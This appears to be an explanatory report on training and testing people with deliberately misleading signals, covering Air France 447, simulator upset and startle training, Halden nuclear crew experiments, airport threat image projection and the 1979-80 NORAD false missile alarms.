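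SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) said that the first issue of a draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, would not cover information security or human factors, so manufacturers will need other standards for spoofed signals and for pilots' responses to a misled system. EASA does address pilots in its conference paper. It warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

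The draft standard goes up to level C, which normally corresponds to a major hazard, and EASA's initial limits also allow that level. Boeing classified unwanted MCAS movement as a major hazard. The restriction to less critical functions therefore protects passengers only if manufacturers classify hazards correctly. That may depend on whether their simulator tests include the false reading and all the alerts that come with it.

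## Training pilots with misleading instruments

When an airliner's computers detect conflicting sensor readings, they may disconnect the autopilot and leave the pilots to work out which instruments to trust. Airlines prepare crews for this by showing them false readings in a flight simulator. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had all done such an exercise but still lost control when their airspeed readings failed.

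### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The ice blocked its pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the final report by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot then disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11°, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

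The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds at first, and after about a minute all three speed displays agreed again, at 185 knots. By then the stall warning was sounding, but the copilot kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft soon met the air at such a steep angle that the probes could no longer measure its speed, and the readings failed again.

This second failure made the stall warning misleading too. The warning depended on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers rejected when the measured speed was too low. It stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall was getting worse. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it.

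The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the crew's screens listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the wrong airspeed itself.

One of Air France Flight 447's two copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings about six months before the crash, and the other about four months before. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. BEA found that pilots in earlier incidents had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure and tended to dismiss stall warnings as false.

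### Flying by pitch and power

The procedure works because, at a given weight, altitude and flap setting, a particular nose angle and engine thrust produce a predictable speed. Pilots can therefore set the angle and thrust and ignore the speed display. On Flight 447, the nose had been about 2.5° above the horizon in cruise. If the crew had held roughly that angle and kept the thrust steady, the aircraft would probably have flown safely until the ice cleared.

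The nose angle is a useful guide only while the aircraft is flying normally. If *θ* is the nose angle, *α* the angle of attack and *γ* the angle of the flight path above the horizon, then with the wings level

*θ* = *α* + *γ*.

In level flight *γ* is zero, so the nose angle equals the angle of attack. In the last recorded moment of Flight 447, the nose was 16° above the horizon, but the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet a minute while moving forward at 107 knots. Assuming no wind, its path was 45° below the horizon and its angle of attack was about 61°. To a pilot who looked only at the nose angle, the aircraft would have seemed to be climbing.

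### Setting up a false airspeed

The procedure was in use before the accident, but the US only later required pilots to practise it. The FAA's *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015) explains that, from March 2019, US airlines must train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The training normally requires a full flight simulator of at least Level C, the second-highest of four grades. Congress had ordered upset training after another accident, the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop.

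In the FAA's sample exercise, the aircraft is in cloud near its maximum altitude. The instructor simulates a blocked or iced probe, or a failed air data computer, so that one or two airspeed indicators give false readings. Whichever pilot notices should say so. The pilot flying then keeps control with pitch and power and calls for the checklist, while the other watches the altitude and nose angle. The FAA lists large thrust changes and excessive control movements among the common mistakes.

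Some of the airspeed failures an instructor can simulate are harder to recognise than others. An airspeed indicator works from the difference between the pressure in a probe and that of the surrounding air. If ice seals the probe completely, the pressure inside stays fixed while the outside pressure falls as the aircraft climbs, so the displayed speed rises. At 35,000 feet and a displayed speed of 275 knots, a climb of 1,000 feet would raise the reading to about 286 knots, even if the aircraft were slowing down. A pilot who raised the nose to lose speed would make the reading rise further. If ice blocks the probe's inlet but leaves its drain hole open, the pressure escapes and the reading drops instead. An indicator stuck at one value is easier to recognise than either of these failures.

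Pilots first practise the recovery manoeuvres with advance notice, then meet problems in scenarios that resemble ordinary flights. The FAA advises instructors not to announce these scenarios beforehand, because noticing the problem is part of the exercise. It also warns them not to use surprise to trap pilots or destroy their confidence.

Afterwards, the instructor reviews the crew's decisions and explains where the simulator may have behaved differently from the aircraft. After the airspeed exercise, they also discuss any angle-of-attack indications the crew could have used. After upset recovery practice, the instructor can use recorded forces to show pilots whether they pulled too hard or too gently.

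In training, a pilot who reacts badly repeats the exercise until the response meets the standard, while a check decides whether the pilot stays qualified. The FAA says airlines should not include upset training in checks, which gives pilots room to make mistakes and learn from them. But a record that every pilot completed the training doesn't show how many coped at the first attempt, and a pilot may get only one attempt in a real emergency.

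### How long pilots take to notice a failed instrument

*General Aviation Pilot Performance Following Unannounced In-Flight Loss of Vacuum System* (Roy and Beringer, 2002) measured how long pilots took to report a failure they didn't expect. Forty-one volunteers flew real single-engine aircraft. A hood and polarised panels hid the view ahead, as if the aircraft were in cloud. During a climb, an evaluator secretly switched off the supply that drove the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level.

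The 25 pilots in a Piper Archer, who also lost their heading indicator, took 6.9 minutes on average to say that something was wrong. Seven minutes is therefore close to the average for this group, though people sometimes quote it as the longest time. The average overstates how long the pilots took to notice the problem, because the gyroscopes took time to run down and some pilots tried to adjust the instrument before they spoke.

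A warning light helped very little, because only one of the eight Archer pilots who had one noticed it. Pilots who had practised on a desktop simulator for half an hour took 4.9 minutes, compared with 7.6 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

All the Archer pilots kept control, although 32% could not complete their approach to the airport. In the faster Beechcraft Bonanza, four of 16 pilots lost control and the evaluator had to take over. All four had lost both their attitude and heading instruments.

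Instructors normally train pilots for this failure by covering the "failed" instruments, which leaves out the hardest part because it tells the pilot what has gone wrong and removes the false information. In the experiment, 72% of the Archer pilots left the failed instruments uncovered and tended to keep looking at them.

### Teaching pilots to recover from surprise

Sudden danger can impair a pilot's thinking for up to 30 seconds. Several researchers have therefore tested short routines that help pilots calm down and gather information before deciding what to do.

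*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes a study in which Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, tested 40 two-pilot crews. Half flew a high-altitude scenario modelled on accidents such as Flight 447, with iced probes, no autopilot and a brief stall warning. The others had a landing-gear warning while low on fuel. Some crews first had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a routine: set the nose to the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, then analyse the problem. Evaluators scored the crews from 1 to 5, with 3 as the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

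| Scenario | Untrained crews | Average score | Trained crews | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced probes at high altitude | 9 | 2.67 | 11 | 3.72 |
| Landing-gear warning, low fuel | 10 | 2.60 | 10 | 3.70 |

The gain at high altitude was about one point (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 1.7). That is a large effect, but every crew eventually recovered, so the study doesn't show that the training prevents crashes. It also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, which Gillen named as a subject for further research.

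In 2016, the Dutch research centre NLR trained 40 KLM pilots in classroom and simulator sessions for *Startle Effect Management*, a study for the European regulator EASA. The pilots learned to relax, observe and confirm after an unexpected event. NLR found that those who applied the technique collected information more effectively, and that classroom and simulator training together worked better than classroom training alone. However, pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last. NLR assessed them with KLM's own system for rating behaviour, and better ratings do not necessarily mean safer flying.

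A third experiment measured how well pilots flew. *Startle & Surprise Intervention Training* (van Middelaar, 2018) tested 24 Dutch airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft at Delft University of Technology. All of them learned about startle and practised handling the same failures. Half also learned a four-step method called COOL: calm down, observe, outline, lead.

Two of the four test flights used false readings. In one, the pilots heard a bird hit the aircraft, and then a damaged angle-of-attack sensor set off a false stall warning. Eight of the 12 pilots in each group lowered the nose noticeably, as they should until they know the warning is false. Ten of the 12 pilots who had learned COOL identified the warning as false, compared with eight of the 12 who had not. In the other flight, the displayed airspeed began to fall by one knot per second at take-off. All 24 pilots recognised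 the error and switched to pitch and power. Neither test showed a significant difference between the groups.

The airspeed test was too easy to show a benefit from the training. Every pilot succeeded, and all of them carried a card with the settings for normal flight.

COOL may have delayed some responses. In a third test, a load slid backwards at take-off and pitched the nose up. Pilots who had learned COOL let the nose rise to 26.9° on average and their speed fall to 61 knots, compared with 21.5° and 71 knots for the others. The method begins with a slow breath, held for about three seconds, which could have slowed their reactions. They improved more than the others when extending the flaps pitched the nose up again, but this may partly reflect their poor start.

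The three studies used different training, tasks and scores, so they don't directly contradict one another. Only Gillen found a clear gain in overall performance. This might be because Gillen's routine began with the actions needed to fly the aircraft, whereas COOL began with the pilot's state of mind. The Delft experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a moderate gain.

### Failures that crews have learned to expect

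Pilots can become good at a simulator exercise without becoming good at handling the failure it simulates. Van Middelaar describes a 2012 NASA experiment in which pilots faced familiar problems, such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the problems came in the usual way, but did significantly worse when the same problems came unexpectedly. Most then misjudged the problem, missed steps or became confused.

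Practice with a standard failure still has value. In *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming*, Ranaudo (2018) recalls an engine surging just after take-off, a few hundred feet up in cloud with 17 passengers on board. After years of simulator training for that emergency, Ranaudo shut the engine down almost automatically and landed safely. A fixed drill works well if the pilot has identified the problem correctly, but the crew of Flight 447 never identified theirs.

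An earlier Delft study found that varied exercises helped pilots handle surprising problems related to their training. An instructor teaching pilots to deal with false airspeed readings could vary the altitude, the number of faulty indicators and the direction of the error, and sometimes include a flight on which nothing fails. According to the magazine Flying, the BEA also recommended better simulators and more realistic exercises after the loss of Flight 447.

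Crews always know they are in a simulator, much as a language model may infer it is in a test. Bürki-Cohen, in *Technical Challenges of Upset Recovery Training*, calls the result a "simulator mindset" and attributes much of it to how radio traffic is simulated. One instructor plays every controller and dispatcher, often waits until the crew is free before speaking, and rarely simulates calls to other aircraft. Pilots therefore miss both the interruptions of a real flight and useful clues, such as another crew's report of turbulence ahead. Bürki-Cohen recommends realistic radio traffic, full aircraft noise and only essential pauses.

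### Whether simulator training works in a real aircraft

*An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) compared trained and untrained student pilots in the air. The trained group had ten hours of classes and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator. In the second phase, 25 trained and 26 untrained pilots flew an aerobatic aircraft with a safety pilot. Each closed their eyes while the safety pilot put the aircraft into a dangerous attitude, then opened them and tried to recover.

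| Starting attitude | Height lost, trained | Height lost, untrained | Least height lost by safety pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 565 ft | 728 ft | 220 ft |
| Nose low, inverted | 949 ft | 1,069 ft | 350 ft |
| Nose high, upright | 331 ft | 340 ft | Gained 50 ft |
| Nose high, inverted | 382 ft | 465 ft | Gained 30 ft |

Trained pilots lost less height in all four cases, but only the two nose-low differences were statistically significant. The averages for the inverted, nose-low case leave out 14 failed recoveries, six of them by trained pilots. Even after 20 hours of instruction, the trained pilots performed much more like the untrained ones than like the safety pilots. Rogers and colleagues estimated that airlines typically gave pilots about four hours of classes and perhaps one hour in a simulator.

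The simulator was least accurate near the stall, which may explain the weaker nose-high results, because nose-high recoveries take place near the stall and fast nose-low recoveries mostly do not. For example, a pilot who pulled too hard out of a dive and stalled could recover the real aircraft by relaxing the pull slightly. In the simulator, the pilot had to push until the aircraft was weightless for a second or two. A pilot who learned to do this in the simulator would push much too far in the real aircraft and lose height.

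Airline simulators can have the same weakness, because manufacturers often lack flight data for a full stall. Ranaudo explains that simulator makers may instead build a representative model from wind-tunnel data, calculations and expert opinion. Test pilots then judge whether it behaves plausibly. Instructors can use a simulator that doesn't meet the FAA's requirements to teach pilots how to respond to an approaching stall, but not how to recover from a full one. The FAA tells instructors to stop an exercise if the simulated aircraft goes beyond the conditions in which the simulator is known to be accurate.

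Very few ground simulators can reproduce the sustained forces of a real upset. Calspan and NASA therefore compared a ground simulator with a modified Learjet that can imitate the handling of other aircraft in flight. Pilots who first trained on the ground performed better in a real upset, but ground training alone did not bring them to a satisfactory standard.

These experiments tested physical recovery, not whether pilots could diagnose a false reading. In training for unreliable airspeed, a simulator may be most useful before the stall, when the crew still has to recognise the error and hold the aircraft steady. The simulator can represent both the instruments and the aircraft well in those conditions.

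### False terrain warnings from satellite spoofing

Airliners near several conflict zones now encounter forged satellite signals, and a false position can spread from the navigation display to other systems. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If the false position lies among mountains, the system may issue a "pull up" warning when there is no high ground nearby. The fault can persist after the aircraft leaves the area.

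A crew that has heard several false warnings may ignore a true one, as pilots in BEA's earlier incidents ignored stall warnings. But even a warning that is usually false can be worth obeying. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *h* the harm of ignoring a true one and *c* the cost of a needless climb. The crew should climb if

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If hitting a mountain is a million times worse than a needless climb, the crew should respond to a terrain warning even when only one in 100,000 is true. At cruising altitude, far above any mountain, the chance that a warning is true is effectively zero, and a sudden climb could bring the aircraft close to another one. The crew can't rule out the danger so easily on a night approach through hills.

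Crews can check a suspect position against ground radio beacons and the inertial sensors. Near the ground, a radio altimeter gives an independent height because it measures the distance to the surface directly. A realistic exercise would therefore leave these sources correct while the false position affects the map, the clock and the terrain warnings together. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out related alerts of this kind.

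The FAA advises airlines to include inaccurate information in training where possible, and gives unreliable airspeed as its example. Training for spoofing needs true warnings as well as false ones, because pilots who met only false warnings in the simulator would learn to ignore them. An instructor could give the crew three false terrain warnings in cruise, then a true one during the descent.

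## Misleading signals in nuclear control rooms, airport screening and missile warning

Pilots and nuclear plant operators who practise with false instrument readings know they are in a simulator, but airport X-ray screeners see fake weapons among passengers' luggage during real work. In the US missile warning system, simulated data once reached live displays by accident, and commanders prepared for a nuclear attack.

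### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open.

The valve's light in the control room showed only whether the electromagnet that opened the valve had power, not whether the valve was open. When the control system cut the power, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

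Another instrument gave a correct reading that the operators misunderstood. As cooling water escaped, steam formed and pushed water into the tank that regulates pressure, raising its water level. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve that stopped the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

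The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators' training simulator could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell. The operators had therefore never been able to practise with the readings they faced that morning. Their training also hadn't covered accidents with several failures at once.

Simulator training expanded greatly after the accident. US operators now take part of their licensing examination in a simulator, normally one that copies their own control room. Instructors choose the faults and the crew doesn't know what will go wrong. Engineers check the simulator's behaviour against data from the real plant, and operators who fail a test have to retrain before they return to duty.

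### Fourteen crews and a missing radiation alarm

A large experiment in Halden, Norway, measured how crews cope when an expected signal is missing. Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011), in *International HRA Empirical Study*, describe how 14 crews of licensed operators faced a broken steam generator tube in a simulator. ("HRA" stands for human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task.)

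In this type of plant, hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes in three steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side. The crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it.

In the simple version, radiation alarms indicated the leak almost at once. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at nearly the same time as the leak, and the researchers made the radiation indicators on the steam side fail.

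| | Plain version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to isolate the leak | 16 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Fastest crew | 10 min 23 s | 19 min 59 s |
| Slowest crew | 21 min 52 s | 45 min 27 s |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews counted as successful | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

All 14 crews took longer in the complex version, but all eventually isolated the leak. In the plain version, two crews exceeded the limit, but the researchers excused one because it had correctly started with a procedure for small leaks. The limits came partly from instructors' expectations, so a late crew had not necessarily caused an accident.

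The emergency procedure helps explain the delay. In one step, the crew checks for radiation and, if there is any, switches to the procedure for a broken tube. Otherwise, the crew moves on. Some crews had already noticed the water rising in one steam generator but still moved on because the step required it. Most crews eventually diagnosed the leak from the water level, without a step directing them to the right procedure.

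The missing alarms don't account for the whole delay, because the crews also had to deal with the broken steam pipe. A third version, with the broken pipe and working radiation indicators, would have separated the two effects.

### A leaking valve shown as closed

Later in the complex version, the researchers recreated the problem at Three Mile Island on a smaller scale. After the crew used a relief valve to lower the pressure, the valve stayed slightly open, passing about 6% of its full flow. The valve's indicator correctly showed "open" for seven crews and wrongly showed "closed" for the other seven. The crews had five minutes to order the backup valve shut.

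With the correct indicator, all seven crews did so, in 50 seconds on average. With the false one, none did it in time. One crew took just under six minutes, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never did it.

The five-minute limit makes this result look worse than it was. Bye and colleagues explain that the leak was too small to cause a clear fall in pressure during that time, so most crews had no obvious reason to doubt the indicator. The crews' later actions are more informative, because clearer signs of a leak appeared after the five minutes. Two of the three crews that never closed the backup valve moved to a suitable procedure fairly quickly, but the third never understood that it had a valve problem.

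### Water gauges that stuck above the limit

The same crews also faced a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. If the level falls below 12% in two of the three generators, the crew should start "bleed and feed", which cools the reactor directly by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. In the complex version, two of the three gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so the readings never met the condition for starting bleed and feed.

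According to *The International HRA Empirical Study*, a 2014 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, seven of the ten crews whose runs were usable started bleed and feed only after the steam generators had boiled dry when the gauges gave false readings. In the version without false gauges, all ten started in time. Of the three crews that succeeded with the false gauges, only one had worked out the true water level. The other two started because the reactor pressure reached a separate limit.

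Two of the late crews suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply. In one, the operators doubted the readings but their supervisor disagreed. A crew can therefore detect a false reading and still not act on it.

The estimated time from the steam generators drying out to core damage was 25 minutes. All seven late crews started bleed and feed within that time, though one had only about a minute left. By then, the false readings had become flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to see.

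### Limits of the Halden results

The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, but they knew they were in a research simulator. They had about eight hours of preparation because the simulator used computer screens, while their own plant had conventional panels. The NRC acknowledges that simulated emergencies may be less stressful than real ones.

Each crew also had only three people, fewer than it would have at its plant. In the test with false gauges, the operator who would normally watch the water levels also had to do an absent colleague's work. Some of the late responses may therefore be due to the experiment's staffing as much as to the false gauges.

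*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) warns that these scenarios are rare in reality and don't represent the usual state of safety at nuclear plants. It also describes a US follow-up with four crews, in which a meter showed full water flow to the steam generators while an open valve diverted the water.

### How well analysts predicted the failures

The Halden experiment was mainly meant to test the methods that safety analysts use to predict human error. Thirteen teams estimated how likely crews were to fail at each task, without seeing the results. They had detailed descriptions of the scenarios, including the false valve indicator.

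As a group, the teams correctly gave the highest failure probabilities to the hardest tasks, but many of those probabilities were too low. One team estimated a 2.5% chance that a crew with the false "closed" indicator would miss the time limit. If that were right and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven missing it would be about six in a trillion. The team had assumed that crews following a procedure no longer needed to diagnose the situation, but in the simulator, diagnosing it during the procedure was the difficult part.

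Different teams' predictions for the same task with the broken tube could also differ by a factor of up to about 100, even without the highest and lowest estimates. No method's predictions were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Many teams made the opposite mistake about the crews that started bleed and feed late. Standard methods assume that a crew that has failed once is at least as likely to fail again, so the teams expected many of these crews to miss the later deadline too, but none did. New evidence can correct a crew's mistaken picture of the plant as the situation develops.

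The NRC recommends using the results to improve prediction methods, procedures and training, but cautions against putting the failure rates directly into a plant's risk calculations. With no failures in ten runs, for example, the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 17%.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Threat Image Projection tests airport screeners while they work. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners know that this happens but not when. The test has four stages:

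1. **Insertion.** The software picks a forbidden item from a library and places it in the image of a bag on the belt. Some systems instead show a stored image of a whole bag with a forbidden item inside.
2. **Response.** The screener either presses a button to report a threat or clears the bag.
3. **Feedback.** A message says whether the screener found or missed a fake item. If the screener reported a threat and the software had not inserted one, the message says so, and the bag needs a closer look. After a fake item, the screener has to check the real bag again without it.
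4. **Scoring.** The software records the result under the screener's name.

Researchers often combine the detection rate *H* with the false-alarm rate *F* in a measure called sensitivity,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A screener who detects 80% of threats with 10% false alarms has a *d*′ of about 2.1. So does one who detects 90% with 20% false alarms. The second screener isn't better at telling weapons from harmless objects, only readier to raise the alarm. In real luggage, *F* is also uncertain, because an alarm without a fake item could be a response to a real one.

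Estimating one screener's detection rate reliably takes a lot of data. If a screener finds 40 of 50 fake items, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), recommended combining data over longer periods and using a large, representative image library. They also advised allowing for the difficulty of each image, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to find than a gun lying flat.

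Airports can use the scores to decide which screeners need training and to check whether the training worked. In a 2007 study, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter found that computer training helped screeners detect more projected items at work, including items that had not appeared in the training. Using the scores this way nationally requires complete records. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Transportation Security Administration's testing data were incomplete and that the agency was not making full use of them.

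### Rare threats and visible edits

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers in the study looked for tools among other objects in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage.

| Share of pictures with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Wolfe and other colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. In a 2007 study, they concluded that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to recognise one. Short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again.

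Threat Image Projection could help in a similar way. Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and the software adds a fake one to the X-ray image of one bag in 100. The screener then sees about 1,000 times as many weapons. But this makes real weapons easier to find only if they look like the fake ones. If screeners can recognise the fakes, adding them doesn't make weapons seem more common, and the scores measure how well people spot edited images.

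Crude editing can reveal that an item in an X-ray image is fake. When X-rays pass through two objects, the fraction that gets through both is the product of the fractions that would get through each alone. If 40% get through the contents of a bag and 30% would get through a knife, only 12% should get through both. Software that pasted in the knife at 30% would make it too bright. Other clues are a blade that sticks out of the bag, an unnaturally sharp outline, and a picture that the screener has seen before. A stored image of a whole bag avoids the pasting problem, but it looks wrong to anyone who can see the real bag on the belt.

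Testers can insert images of harmless objects to check whether screeners react to the editing itself, as with the rendered cars in driving tests. Screeners should stop bags with an inserted umbrella no more often than bags with a real one. Testers can also compare the results with those of covert tests, which need no image editing because an inspector carries a real object through the checkpoint.

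### Simulated missiles on live displays

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. The number of missiles was 1,400 in headlines from the National Security Archive, a research institute. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains that data from a test scenario had entered the computers processing real warnings.

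NORAD passed the warning to other command posts, and senior officials met to assess it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The president's airborne command post took off without the president.

The false data had not affected the sensors, so officers could use them to check the warning. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that radar sites also detected no missiles. Some officials were sceptical from the start because US–Soviet tensions were fairly low at the time. They might have been more willing to believe the screens in a crisis.

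Many accounts say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion, because the data came from software that simulated an attack and was itself being tested. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of work. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been responsible.

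The Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. US Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that some false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control.

### Separating test data from live data

After the false alarm, NORAD moved software testing out of its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain to a separate facility it built in Colorado Springs for $16 million. The computers there worked like the live ones, so engineers could feed simulated attacks into new software, and even overload it, without a connection to the live warning system. GAO concluded that this kind of false alarm should not happen again.

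Airports can mix test and live data because the software keeps a record of which items are fake and alerts the screener within seconds, while the bag is still at the checkpoint. A missile warning goes to several command posts at once, and their crews may begin to act before anyone can withdraw it.

Even with separate computers, test data could still cause false alarms. To check its communication lines, NORAD sent the command posts messages in the same format as real attack warnings, normally with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty component replaced the zeros with other numbers, and the command posts received warnings of a mass attack. The same component caused another false alarm three days later.

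NORAD then replaced these messages with ordinary communications tests and added software to check that each outgoing warning matched the data behind it. It also installed a display that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving. The test facility could not have prevented the June alarms, because the faulty component was only in the live system.
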